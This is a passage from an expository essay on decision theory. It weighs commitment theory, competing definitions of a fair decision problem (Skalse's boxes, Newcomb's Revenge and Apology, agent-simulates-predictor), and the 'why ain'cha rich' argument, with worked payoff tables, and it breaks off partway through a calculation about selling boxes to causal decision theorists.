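*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, a 2026 essay, accepts that an act can be irrational even if committing to it was good. Its author invites readers to make a "great commitment" to do whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance, from now on. People who make this commitment will pay the driver who rescued them and refuse the blackmailer, as followers of FDT do. They need not believe that these acts are rational or that their choices affect the past. On this view, decision theory studies which choices are rational, and commitment theory studies how we should make our future selves depart from those choices.

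The author calls the great commitment tautologically good. Under CDT, this is true only of its effects on future predictions, and a Predictor may already have made its prediction. The author replies that nobody has modelled human beings closely enough for this to matter. To exploit it, a Predictor would have to distinguish people who were going to make the commitment from people who already followed FDT. The reply is plausible for human beings, but not for a program whose code someone has already read.

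It can also be hard to tell which commitment would have been good. When an agent plays against a copy of herself, this depends on whether she should suppose that the copy's choice changes with her own. The author treats that as a separate question, which divides CDT from EDT. In a $10 ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split the money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. One reader commenting on the commitment essay asked whether he had just committed himself to always demanding $9 in this game. That commitment is profitable if the other player gives in, but if both players have made it, neither gets anything.

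Another commenter objected that the essay gives up on the meaning of "rational" too early, and that we should first rule out a simpler account on which we would never need to force our future selves to be irrational. The author answered that rationality might have two facets, one for decisions and one for commitments, and that the proposal was mainly meant to start conversations with people who find FDT absurd. In *Decision theory and metaphysics*, which introduces a series of essays, the same author calls commitment theory the starting point and argues that the full view also requires metaphysical claims.

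The author says that commitment theory and FDT give the same practical recommendations, but they differ for someone who has never made the commitment. If she first hears about the boxes after the Predictor has made its forecast, FDT recommends taking one box. A follower of CDT in her position has no commitment to honour, and making one now would cost her $1,000 without putting anything in the opaque box.

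## Judging whether a problem is a fair test of a decision theory

For any decision theory, we can invent a Predictor that finds out who follows it and gives $1,000,000 to everyone who doesn't. The theory's followers will end up poorer than everyone else, however good its advice is. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore concede that no theory can outperform all others in every problem. They mention a game that punishes people who would take the $100 in the cosmic ray problem described earlier. Followers of CDT would lose this game, but only because CDT gives the right advice about the $100. Anyone who counts the payoffs in Newcomb's problem against CDT has to explain how that problem differs from this game.

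### Does the Predictor reward irrationality?

According to Gibbard and Harper, Newcomb's problem shows only that irrational people will get rich if a good forecaster chooses to reward them. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, agrees. On this view, two-boxers never had a million dollars to take or leave, because the Predictor had reserved the money for people who choose badly.

A causal decision theorist can compare this with the earlier case of choosing alphabetically. "Alphabetical decision theory" is terrible, but its followers would prosper if a Predictor paid people for following it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that we already know alphabetical decision theory is bad, because it gives bad advice almost everywhere else. They say we can't assume the same about FDT, since the two sides disagree about whether one-boxing is rational. They also deny that the two Predictors are alike, since Newcomb's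 penalises two-boxers whatever their reasoning.

In *An introduction to Newcomblike problems*, Soares contrasts a game that your own program loses whether it presses the green button or the blue one with Newcomb's problem, which anyone can win by taking one box. A causal decision theorist will answer that only people who were already going to take one box when the Predictor examined them can win. An agent who finds the box empty cannot win the million by leaving the $1,000 behind.

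Lewis thought that neither side could refute the other. He also asked whether the Predictor could turn the tables on EDT by openly rewarding whichever choice EDT rejects. Suppose it announces that it will leave the million only if it forecasts that choice. EDT prefers one box when

P(million | one box) > P(million | both boxes) + 0.001

If EDT rejects one-boxing, the Predictor leaves the million for one-boxers. The probability of getting the million is then close to 1 given one-boxing and close to 0 given two-boxing, so EDT recommends one-boxing after all. If EDT rejects two-boxing, the Predictor leaves the million for two-boxers, and EDT recommends two-boxing. If EDT is indifferent, the Predictor never leaves a million, so taking both boxes is better by $1,000 and EDT isn't indifferent.

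The game is impossible because once a follower of EDT believes that a choice goes with a million dollars, making that choice is good news, so EDT recommends it. Some people suggested to Lewis that such a person might be certain she will do whatever EDT recommends, expect no million, and take both boxes. He answered that someone who is still deliberating isn't yet certain what she will do. To make followers of EDT poorer, a Predictor has to surprise them or use a different kind of rule.

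### Two definitions of fairness

Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand. They admit that this definition is informal and that nobody has made it precise. In their view, FDT appears to do better than CDT and EDT in fair problems, and they have been unable to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival.

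The requirement of accurate beliefs excludes problems in which we lie to the agent. Suppose we tell people that option A pays $10 and option B pays nothing, when the reverse is true. Followers of CDT, EDT and FDT all choose A and get nothing, while someone who always does the opposite of what CDT recommends gets $10. That doesn't make doing the opposite a good way to make decisions. The example comes from the comments on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a 2026 essay in defence of FDT.

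The requirement about behaviour excludes the alphabetical Predictor and admits Newcomb's problem. The problems it admits are roughly those described earlier as decision-determined. Yudkowsky's *Fair problem class* defines a fair problem more briefly as one whose payoffs may depend on an agent's choices and policies but not directly on her algorithm.

The shorter definition doesn't mention accurate beliefs, and it doesn't count only the agent's behaviour in the problem at hand. A policy can also cover what she would do in a different problem, so the same problem can be fair under one definition and unfair under the other.

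### Skalse's two boxes

*A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) shows how to build, for any decision theory XDT, a problem that seems fair but defeats XDT. The agent may take only one of two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box is empty if XDT permits taking it in this problem, and otherwise holds $2,000. The agent knows all this.

Skalse assumes that a satisfactory theory always permits at least one option, which leaves three possibilities:

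| XDT permits | Opaque box holds | A follower of XDT gets | The better box holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Either box | $0 | $1,000 or $0 | $1,000 |

In every case, some rival theory recommends the better box. If XDT permits either box, a follower who happens to take the transparent one loses nothing, but XDT would also have permitted the choice that left her with no money. Adding a clause to XDT that specifies which box to take would make it a new theory, and Skalse could set up new boxes with a rule that mentions that theory. If a theory's advice depends on the agent's prior beliefs, the rule can mention those as well.

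When the named theory is FDT, a follower of FDT reasons that if her procedure's output were "opaque", the opaque box would be empty and she would get nothing. If its output were "transparent", she would get $1,000. She therefore takes the transparent box, even though she knows the opaque box holds $2,000. Followers of CDT and EDT can work out what FDT recommends, and since their own choices don't affect its recommendation, they take the opaque box and earn $1,000 more than she does.

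The person who fills the boxes doesn't need to know who will open them. He works out what FDT permits, fills the opaque box accordingly, and gives the same amount to everyone who takes the same box. So the payoff depends only on the agent's act, and her beliefs are accurate. The problem is fair under a literal reading of the definition in Yudkowsky and Soares, and FDT does worse on it than both of its main rivals.

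Skalse adds that causal decision theorists can't use their usual excuse here. James Joyce has argued that followers of EDT do better in Newcomb's problem only because they usually face a full box and so have better options. In Skalse's problem, every agent faces the same boxes with the same contents. The problem also avoids the objection that nobody can forecast people as accurately as Newcomb's problem requires, because it doesn't involve forecasting the agent. Someone only has to work out what a theory permits, which the theory's own followers must be able to do.

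CDT's position is stranger when the rule mentions CDT. Let p be the probability that the agent gives to the opaque box being full. Taking it is worth p × $2,000, so CDT permits taking it if p is at least 0.5, but then the box is empty. If p is below 0.5, CDT doesn't permit taking it, and the box is full. A follower of CDT therefore can't have accurate beliefs about the box, much as she can't avoid Death, who is always in the city she chooses. We could exclude the problem on that ground, but the same reason doesn't apply to FDT, whose follower knows exactly what both boxes hold.

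### Are the agents facing the same problem?

One could reply that the agents in Skalse's example aren't really facing the same problem. He distinguishes three things this might mean:

- Two situations are physically equivalent if they offer the same acts, and each act has the same consequences with the same value.
- They are experientially equivalent if the agents observe the same things before choosing.
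- They are epistemically equivalent if the agents give the same probability to every proposition.

A follower of XDT and a follower of its rival see the same boxes with the same money inside. But if they know which theories they follow, they have different beliefs about what they will do and about how their choices are connected with the contents of the opaque box. Their situations are physically and experientially equivalent but not epistemically equivalent. If only epistemically equivalent situations count as the same problem, the rival hasn't outperformed XDT on the same problem.

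This reply makes Newcomb's problem much harder to use as a test. Suppose the Predictor is 99 percent accurate and the agents know which theories they follow. A follower of EDT expects to take one box, so she is 99 percent confident that the opaque box is full. A follower of CDT expects to take both, so he gives it only a 1 percent chance of being full. On this view they face different problems, so we can't fairly compare her average winnings of $990,000 with his $11,000. We could do so only if the agents couldn't foresee their own choices.

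Skalse also considers the reply that XDT gives the right advice even though its followers get less, just as a decision not to buy a lottery ticket can be rational even if the ticket would have won. The comparison is poor because the buyer doesn't know which ticket will win, whereas a follower of XDT can work out what is in each box. A better version of the reply is that XDT should recommend the transparent box because its followers get $1,000 if it does and nothing if it recommends the opaque one.

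That sounds like FDT's own reasoning, and its supporters could accept it. But a follower of the rival theory surely isn't making a mistake when she takes the $2,000. What is rational would then depend on which theory an agent already follows, even when two agents want the same thing and face the same boxes. Skalse doubts this makes sense unless we return to the claim that the agents face different problems.

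### Acting differently from a copy

Yudkowsky and Soares had noted a similar difficulty in a footnote. In their examples, Fiona follows FDT and Carl follows CDT. If the host of a game has a copy of Fiona and punishes anyone who does the same as the copy, Fiona always loses, while Carl might win. The punishment depends only on what the player and the copy do, not on how the player chooses.

They still regard this game as unfair to Fiona. They would compare her result with Carl's result in a different game, one that punishes anyone who acts like a copy of Carl, so that each player faces the same handicap.

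We can treat Skalse's boxes this way. Fiona gets $1,000 when the rule mentions FDT. When the rule mentions CDT, Carl gets either $1,000 or nothing, because the opaque box is empty whenever he is willing to take it. Fiona therefore does at least as well as Carl on this comparison.

Schwarz describes another case of this kind in *On Functional Decision Theory*. A man is certain that having children would make him miserable, but he would much rather be miserable than never have existed. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, so FDT recommends that he have them. A follower of CDT with the same father stays childless and has a much better life. If the father had also followed CDT, though, his son would probably never have been born.

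The swap is easy in these examples because we know whose copy is involved. Yudkowsky and Soares admit they have no general method for turning a problem that is unfair to one theory into a matching problem for another, and that some problems may have no match. Suppose the host has a machine that resembles Fiona in some ways and Carl in others. Before we could swap it, we would have to decide whose procedure it runs, which depends on when two processes compute the same function. FDT's critics say that question has never been answered.

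### Newcomb's Revenge

The remaining part of the definition is the phrase "in the problem at hand". Schwarz describes a case called Newcomb's Revenge that challenges it. The boxes are the usual ones, but the Predictor has tried to find out what the agent would do in the original Newcomb's problem. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box here if it concluded that she would take both boxes there, and left the opaque box empty if it concluded that she would take only one.

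Everyone should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, including followers of FDT, because the Predictor forecasts their choice in the original Newcomb problem, not this one. If the Predictor is right, people who would two-box in the original get $1,001,000 and people who would one-box get $1,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares briefly mention a mind reader who pays people for being two-boxers in Newcomb's problem, which their definition of a fair problem excludes. Schwarz doesn't see why Newcomb's Revenge, where the Predictor gives a million dollars to people disposed to two-box, should be less fair than the original, where the money goes to people disposed to one-box. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, a 2026 essay by the blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog, uses a similar case to argue that Newcomb's problem is unfair in exactly the same way.

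Another essay, *Functional Decision Theory vs Causal Decision Theory*, calls this case the Inverse Newcomb's Problem and adds up what people earn if they play both games. A follower of CDT makes $1,000 in the original and $1,001,000 in the inverse, or $1,002,000 in total. A follower of FDT who takes one box in the original makes $1,000,000 there and $1,000 in the inverse, or $1,001,000 in total, which is $1,000 less than the follower of CDT.

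But a follower of FDT who knew that she would play both games wouldn't take one box in the original. Suppose a fair coin decides which of the two games she plays, and she knows this. If she is disposed to take one box in the original, she averages

½ × $1,000,000 + ½ × $1,000 = $500,500

and if she is disposed to take both, she averages

½ × $1,000 + ½ × $1,001,000 = $501,000

FDT therefore recommends taking both boxes, and its followers earn as much as followers of CDT. The coin also combines the two games into one problem, in which the agent's payoff depends only on what she would do in that problem. So Yudkowsky and Soares should count the combined problem as fair, and FDT does no worse than CDT on it.

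*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* concludes that FDT fails in Newcomb's Revenge only if the Predictor deceives the simulated agent about which game she is in. The Predictor simulates an agent facing the original Newcomb problem. If she knew that the real game was Newcomb's Revenge, she would take both boxes and earn the real agent the million.

Newcomb's Revenge does not have to rely on deception. Suppose the simulated agent knows that she might be in a simulation for Newcomb's Revenge, but correctly believes that the original problem is much more common. She should then take one box. By the earlier averages, a one-boxing disposition gains $999,000 in the original and loses $1,000,000 in Newcomb's Revenge, so it has the higher expected payoff as long as the original is slightly more likely. The real agents who meet Newcomb's Revenge will still get only $1,000. A supporter of FDT can say that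 these agents took a good bet and lost, but can't object that the problem relied on a lie.

### Mirror images and weights

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* also gives Newcomb's Revenge a mirror image, Newcomb's Apology. This time the Predictor fills the opaque box if the agent would take one box in the original problem. Again everybody takes both boxes, but now the one-boxers find the million. With perfect Predictors, the payoffs are:

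| Disposition in the original problem | Original | Newcomb's Revenge | Newcomb's Apology |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Two-boxing | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The essay proposes that we give each problem a weight, multiply a theory's payoff in each problem by that weight, and add the results. Let n be the weight of the original, r that of Newcomb's Revenge and a that of Newcomb's Apology. The one-boxers' lead over the two-boxers is

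n × $999,000 − r × $1,000,000 + a × $1,000,000

If r and a are equal, the last two terms cancel and the one-boxers lead by n × $999,000. Likewise, a Predictor that pays people for following CDT cancels out one that pays them for following FDT. The essay concludes that only the fair problems affect the comparison, and that FDT does better on many of them.

The result depends on which problems we pair. *Functional Decision Theory vs Causal Decision Theory* in effect pairs the original problem with Newcomb's Revenge and leaves out Newcomb's Apology. If n = r and a = 0, the two-boxers lead by r × $1,000. A commenter on that essay described the game that the other essay calls Newcomb's Apology, and argued that it is the proper mirror image of Newcomb's Revenge. A causal decision theorist can reply that the original problem also needs a mirror image, since it too gives a million dollars only to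 people with one disposition. We can't settle which pairing is right by symmetry alone, because we first have to know whether the original is fair.

The weights can change what FDT recommends. A reply in the comments on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* imagines a version of Newcomb's problem with prizes of $1 and $1,000, and a version of Newcomb's Revenge with prizes of $1 million and $1 billion. An agent who might be in either game, and who cares equally about both, should take both boxes in the smaller game to win the billion in the larger one. We can't determine what FDT recommends in the smaller game without specifying which problems the agent might face and how much each one matters.

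The natural weight for each problem is how likely people are to meet it. Schwarz says that without more information about the world, we don't know whether the original Newcomb's problem or Newcomb's Revenge is more likely. A reader of his post objected that people constantly decide whom to trust by judging character, as in Parfit's hitchhiker, and seldom reward others for being untrustworthy. One reply was that people also care about integrity, reputation and one another, so fewer real situations have the structure of Newcomb's problem than the monetary payoffs alone suggest. By answering these empirical questions, we would learn which dispositions tend to benefit people, whether or not the problems are fair.

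Bentham's Bulldog makes a more general objection in *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*. FDT's supporters can define the relevant payoffs as those that depend on the output of an agent's procedure, but CDT's supporters can count only what an act causes, and EDT's supporters can count only what it is evidence for. Each theory comes out best by its own measure, so a definition of fairness chosen to suit one theory won't persuade anyone but its supporters.

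### An agent who can simulate the Predictor

In all these cases, the Predictor can follow the agent's reasoning. Gary Drescher described a problem, known as "agent simulates predictor", in which the agent has far more computing power than the Predictor. She can run the Predictor's whole calculation before she chooses, and so learn whether the opaque box is full. The Predictor can't simulate her, but it can reason about her in general terms.

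Suppose she runs the simulation and treats the result as a fixed fact. Taking both boxes is then $1,000 better whatever the result is, so she takes both. The Predictor can foresee this without repeating her calculation, so it leaves the opaque box empty and she gets $1,000. A less powerful agent who couldn't run the simulation, and who took only the opaque box for reasons the Predictor could follow, would get $1,000,000.

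Vladimir Slepnev devised a simpler game with the same feature, which *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* discusses. A human and an agent who can fully simulate him each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the amount they wrote. Otherwise neither gets anything. If the human knows that the agent will foresee his number and choose her best reply, he can write 9. The agent foresees the 9 and writes 1, since any larger number would leave her with nothing. If she couldn't foresee his number, and he expected her to write 5, he would do best to write 5 too, and she would get 5.

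Extra ability doesn't always hurt. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, the 2026 essay that proposed the four-step version of FDT described earlier, mentions an agent who can tell whether she is being simulated. She takes one box in the simulation and both boxes in reality, and leaves with $1,001,000. She profits because the Predictor doesn't notice this ability. In Drescher's problem, the Predictor knows about the agent's ability and can foresee how she will use it.

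Whether Drescher's problem is fair depends on what the Predictor does with reasoning it can't follow. If it leaves the box empty in such cases, two agents might both take one box, one after a short argument and the other after an enormous calculation, and only the first would find the million. The payoff then depends on how they decided, so the problem is unfair under both definitions. As with Nozick's coin, we could instead count running the calculation as one of the agent's choices. The two agents would then have chosen differently, and the problem would be fair.

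A powerful agent could also run the simulation and take one box anyway, as a follower of FDT does when she can see a full box. If the Predictor could establish that she would do this, it would fill the box. Whether the Predictor can establish this depends on what each side can prove about the other. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* describes formal models, one of them due to Slepnev, in which one side has more computing power and the other has stronger axioms, which let it prove more with less calculation. An agent who chooses by searching for proofs takes one box for the right reasons in one of these models, but takes both boxes in another. So we can't tell how an agent will do in this problem just from knowing that she follows an updateless theory.

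### The standards compared

A causal decision theorist might draw on Joyce's complaint about Newcomb's problem to propose her own standard, that a problem is fair only if the boxes contain the same things for every agent, whatever her disposition. This excludes Newcomb's problem, as she would wish, but it allows Skalse's boxes, including the version in which CDT's followers do badly.

The table applies this standard and the two definitions given earlier. It leaves out the requirement that agents be in the same epistemic state because, if agents know their own theories and dispositions, that requirement would exclude every problem listed.

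| Problem | What the payoff depends on, besides the agent's act | Yudkowsky: only choices and policies count | Yudkowsky and Soares: accurate beliefs, and only behaviour in this problem counts | Causal standard: same contents for every agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | A forecast of that act | Fair | Fair | Unfair |
| Reward for choosing alphabetically | How the agent chooses | Unfair | Unfair | Unfair |
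| Skalse's boxes, with a rule about FDT | What FDT permits | Fair | Fair as worded | Fair |
| Acting differently from a copy of Fiona | What the copy does | Fair | Fair as worded, though they call it unfair | Fair |
| Newcomb's Revenge and Newcomb's Apology | A forecast of the agent's choice in the original problem | Fair, if a policy covers other problems | Unfair | Unfair |
| Agent simulates predictor | Whether the Predictor can follow the agent's reasoning | Unfair, unless running the simulation counts as a choice | Unfair, unless running the simulation counts as a choice | Unfair |

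## Judging whether richer agents are more rational

One-boxers usually leave Newcomb's problem with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand. Lewis, who favoured taking both boxes, reported in 1981 that one-boxers liked to taunt people like him: "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Philosophers have since turned the taunt into an argument. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, quotes a version by Arif Ahmed and Huw Price. With its last step spelled out, it runs:

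1. In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box end up richer on average than people who take both.
2. Anyone facing the problem can see this in advance.
3. If an agent wants only money, and can foresee that people who make one choice end up poorer on average than people who make another, it is irrational for her to make the first choice.
4. So it is irrational to take both boxes, and CDT is wrong to recommend it.

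Premise 1 assumes, usually without saying so, that the agent's confidence in the Predictor is justified. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, points out that Nozick described only the confidence itself, and a confident agent might be dealing with a fraud. Without the assumption, we can't conclude anything about who gets rich. With it, premise 1 is true, and premise 2 follows because the agent knows the rules. Lewis accepted premise 2 and said that two-boxers knew what to expect.

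Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, objects that the remaining premise, premise 3, begs the question. The average payoff among people who make a choice is the expected value conditional on that choice, so premise 3 assumes that the agent should follow EDT. He thinks one-boxers should instead argue that the best explanation of why EDT's followers are richer is that EDT's advice is better. To resist this argument, a causal decision theorist has to offer a better explanation.

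Lewis argued that the million was never there for two-boxers to take, but he called the result a standoff. Bales (2018), in *Richness and rationality*, also argues that the taunt can't settle the debate over CDT.

In *Poor one-boxers*, Schwarz, another two-boxer, directs the taunt at one-boxers instead. Imagine people who care only about what they can spend today. Each morning they receive $1,000 if they took both boxes the day before, and $100 if they took one. They then face a small Newcomb problem with $10 in the transparent box and either $100 or nothing in the opaque one. On most days, followers of EDT have $200 to spend and followers of CDT have $1,010. Schwarz thinks it would be unfair for the two-boxers to gloat, since nobody took both boxes to get the next day's $1,000. Schwarz has also argued that comparing riches is relevant only when everyone faces the same choice.

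### Rachel and Irene

James Joyce gave the best-known reply to the taunt "Why ain'cha rich?" in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), as a dialogue between Irene and Rachel, who have met a psychologist on the way to the bank. He offered each of them $1,000. The previous Friday, he had paid $1,000,000 into the account of anyone he expected to refuse. Irene refused and is rich, while Rachel accepted and has $1,000.

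When Irene asks Rachel why she isn't rich, Rachel answers that she isn't the sort of person the psychologist expects to refuse. She knew this about herself, so she had good reason to think that her account was empty and that $1,000 was the most she could get. Irene asks whether Rachel wishes she were more like her. Rachel says she does, and Irene takes this as an admission that accepting was a mistake. Joyce denies that it is. Rachel envies Irene's options, because Irene had a million dollars in the bank whether or not she took the $1,000, but she doesn't envy Irene's refusal, which cost Irene $1,000.

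In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Yudkowsky responds that part of what "rational" means is never envying someone else's mere choices. A rational agent may envy another person's genes if somebody hands out money for genes. But the psychologist would have paid Rachel if she had been going to refuse the money, whatever her reasoning. Yudkowsky concludes that she wishes only that she had been disposed to choose differently.

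Chappell argues in *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* that Yudkowsky has confused a disposition with a choice. Rachel would most like to have a one-boxer's disposition, so that the million is there, and then take the $1,000 as well. This makes sense if a disposition is a tendency that a person can fail to act on. But a good Predictor forecasts what she will actually do, so Rachel is hoping it will predict her wrongly. She can still maintain that once the Predictor has deposited the million, refusing the $1,000 gains her nothing.

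### Blue eyes

Wells develops Joyce's reply with a case he calls Bluecomb. The boxes are the usual ones, but an observer fills the opaque box if he judges that the agent has blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes only the opaque box every month and gets $1,000,000 nearly every time. Green, who has green eyes, takes both and nearly always gets $1,000. Blue ends up much richer, but she forgoes $1,000 a month by leaving the other box, and Green could not have done better. EDT doesn't recommend Blue's mistaken choice, because an agent who knows her eye colour learns nothing about it from what she chooses.

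Wells thinks Newcomb's problem is similar. Suppose the Predictor scans people's brains for a property E, which one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. One-boxers are then rich because people with E usually get a chance at the million and others usually don't. On this account, their wealth is no more evidence of good judgement than Blue's is.

The strength of the comparison depends on what E is. If it is something like a gene, which would have been there whatever the agent's decision procedure recommended, FDT also says to take both boxes. If the scan detects the decision procedure itself, a supporter of FDT will say that one-boxers do get rich because of how they decide. Wells counts everything that an agent's present act can't causally affect as part of her circumstances, and he holds that we shouldn't praise or blame her for those. This puts the scan's result in the same class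 as eye colour. Someone who already doubts that causal influence is the only kind that matters has no reason to draw the line there. But Wells does give causal decision theorists a coherent explanation of why one-boxers are richer, which is enough to block the inference from their riches to EDT.

Ahmed's *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* raises a different challenge, to the claim that two-boxers had no opportunity to win the million. It compares them with people in stories inspired by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In a typical story, a neuroscientist is ready to make a man vote a certain way if he is about to vote otherwise, but never has to, because the man votes that way on his own. Many philosophers say that the man had no opportunity to vote differently. Ahmed argues that anyone who says this cannot also excuse two-boxers by saying that they had no opportunity to win the million.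 His argument doesn't affect causal decision theorists who think the man did have an opportunity to vote differently.

### Equal chances and a poorer follower of EDT

Wells thinks riches are sometimes evidence of rationality. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice, and an agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. People who take it for free gain $1,000 on average, and people who pay lose $2,000. Everyone has the same chance of a cheque, so only their choices can explain the difference. Wells therefore looked for a problem in which agents have equal opportunities but CDT and EDT recommend different choices.

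He calls his problem Newcomb Coin Toss. The box and the prices are as before. After the coin has settled what is in the box, a Predictor forecasts whether the agent will pay for it, and then turns a light on or off:

| | Forecast: she takes it for free | Forecast: she pays |
|---|---|---|
| Box holds the cheque | Light on | A second coin decides |
| Box holds the invoice | A second coin decides | Light off |

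The agent may look at the light before she chooses, or pay a fee of $2,000 to choose without looking.

Suppose that the Predictor is perfect and a follower of EDT sees that the light is on. If she pays for the box, the Predictor expected her to, and in that column the light is on only when the box holds the cheque. She would gain exactly $3,000. If she takes it for free, the chance of a cheque is two thirds, and she can expect

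2/3 × $6,000 − 1/3 × $4,000 = $2,667

so she pays. If the light is off, taking the box for free would mean a certain loss of $4,000. Paying for it would leave a one-third chance of the cheque, and an average loss of $3,667, so she pays again.

Before looking, a follower of EDT knows that paying for the box would waste $3,000, and that she will pay if she looks. She therefore pays the $2,000 fee, takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 on average. A follower of CDT looks at the light, takes the box for free whatever she sees, and gains $1,000 on average. Wells shows that both agents would choose the same way if the Predictor were 99 percent accurate, and concludes that EDT is false. A follower of FDT would also look and take the box for free, because her decision procedure doesn't affect the coin.

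In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, Ahmed (2020) replies that Wells has not described any decision problem in which his claim is true. Ahmed finds four possible decision problems in the example and argues that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in each. He also offers his own case, in which followers of CDT have the same opportunities as followers of EDT but end up worse off.

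To see why the two sides can disagree about such a simple game, we can separate the results by what the agent sees. The table covers people who look at the light, with a perfect Predictor:

| | Light on | Light off | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who then pay | $3,000 (25% of the time) | −$3,667 (75%) | −$2,000 |
| People who then take it for free | $2,667 (75% of the time) | −$4,000 (25%) | $1,000 |

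Among people who have seen the same light, those who pay do better. They do worse overall because they see the light off three times as often as those who don't pay. A defender of EDT can say that only people with the same evidence face the same choice. But the Predictor's rule determines who is in each group, which is also the problem with comparing only the people who receive the termite letter in XOR blackmail. Paying for the box never improves its contents.

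According to Weatherson, Ahmed also complains that the agents differ before they look. The follower of EDT knows that she would go on to pay for the box, while the follower of CDT knows that she wouldn't. Weatherson answers that their beliefs also differ in Newcomb's problem, where the follower of EDT expects a full box and the follower of CDT expects an empty one, so if this difference makes a comparison unfair, the original taunt is unfair too. Wells considers one more excuse, that followers of EDT are poor only because they can't bind themselves to take the box for free. He replies that followers of CDT can't bind themselves either, so this can't explain why they do better.

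Wells's problem also improves on an earlier one by Frank Arntzenius, in which the Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90 percent of their games. Before each game, the agent must either risk $2 to win $1 on the Yankees or risk $1 to win $2 on the Red Sox. A perfect Predictor first tells her whether she will win her bet. Under EDT she always backs the Red Sox, because a winning bet on them pays more and a losing one costs less. She loses 70 cents a game on average. Arntzenius thought that a CDT agent would always back the Yankees and gain 70 cents a game on average. But if she expects to back the Yankees and hears that she will lose, she should infer that the Red Sox will win, and under CDT she should then switch. Wells's problem doesn't have this instability, because taking the box for free is $3,000 better under CDT whatever the agent believes.

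### Money received and money earned

Wells makes opportunities equal by choosing a special problem. In a dialogue in Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a two-boxer called Chloe instead tries to correct for unequal opportunities in any problem. She first proposes to ask how well a one-boxer would have done with the boxes that two-boxers usually get. As she hoped, the one-boxer would have got $1,000 less than a two-boxer.

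Her friend Erica then reminds her of a game with a black door and a white door. There is $100 behind whichever door the Predictor expected the player not to choose, and the Predictor is right 80 percent of the time. Whichever door Chloe picks, she averages $20, and someone choosing the other door in her place would have averaged $80. By her own test, both choices are irrational. The imagined rival also has an unfair advantage, because the Predictor can forecast Chloe's choice but not the rival's.

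Chloe eventually gives up on equal opportunities and compares how much each choice earns. This is the difference between what an agent gets and what she would have got from the other option if the boxes' contents were the same. By this measure, two-boxing earns $1,000 and one-boxing loses $1,000. Either door loses $60, so either choice is permissible. Chloe compares one-boxers to people who inherit a fortune and invest it badly, whose wealth doesn't make them good investors.

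Erica finds a drawback to her new test by considering a case with two envelopes. Envelope Y contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if the Predictor expected the player to take Y, and nothing otherwise. The Predictor is right 90 percent of the time.

| | Average received | Average the other envelope would have paid | Average thrown away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take X | $10 | $20 | $10 |
| Take Y | $20 | $90 | $70 |

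Chloe must take X, because it throws away less, even though people who take Y reliably end up with twice as much. The causal explanation of who gets rich is still consistent. But Chloe could have had a guaranteed $20 in this game, so she can't say that her poverty was unavoidable.

Weatherson uses Gallow's version of CDT to build another game in which EDT's followers do worse. A fair coin lands and the agent sees it. She announces "Up" or "Down". A Predictor who knows her strategy, but hasn't seen the coin, then tries to guess how it landed. It tosses a coin of its own if her announcement gives it no useful information. Her payoffs, in units of value, are:

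| | Predictor guesses heads | Predictor guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, and she says "Up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, and she says "Down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, and she says "Up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, and she says "Down" | 0 | 44 |

Everybody says "Up" on heads. On tails, a follower of EDT reasons that if she says "Down", the Predictor expected this and will correctly guess tails, which pays 44. If she says "Up", it expected "Up" on both sides of the coin and will have to guess at random, which pays an average of 34. She says "Down", and averages 42 over the whole game. Gallow's theory recommends "Up" on tails as well. Its followers keep the Predictor guessing, and average

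(40 + 400 + 40 + 28) / 4 = 127

When the coin lands tails, all the agents know they would have said "Up" on heads, so Weatherson thinks Ahmed can't object that they have different evidence.

Weatherson doesn't conclude that EDT is false. If the 400 were 50, followers of Gallow's theory would average 39.5 and EDT's followers would be richer. Yet that payoff is possible only on heads, where the two theories agree. Which group is richer therefore depends on a number that is irrelevant under both theories on tails, where they disagree. Weatherson infers that defenders of EDT can't coherently use the taunt. He leaves open whether supporters of FDT can. An agent who chooses a whole policy would take the number into account, and would say "Up" on tails only if it was above 60.

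### Selling boxes to followers of CDT

Nobody in Newcomb's problem has to lose money, and a two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty has still taken all the money available. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a bet that is harder for causal decision theorists to explain away. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may purchase one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not choose. Both believe her prediction is 75 percent accurate, and the buyer cannot choose at random in a way that the seller can't predict.

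Let p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's probabilities that the seller predicted the first or the second box, and p₀ his probability that she predicted no purchase. The first box contains money with probability p₀ + p₂ and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to

2p₀ + p₁ + p₂ = 1 + p₀

which is at least 1, so at least one box has a probability of one half or more. Under CDT, that box is worth at least

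½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50

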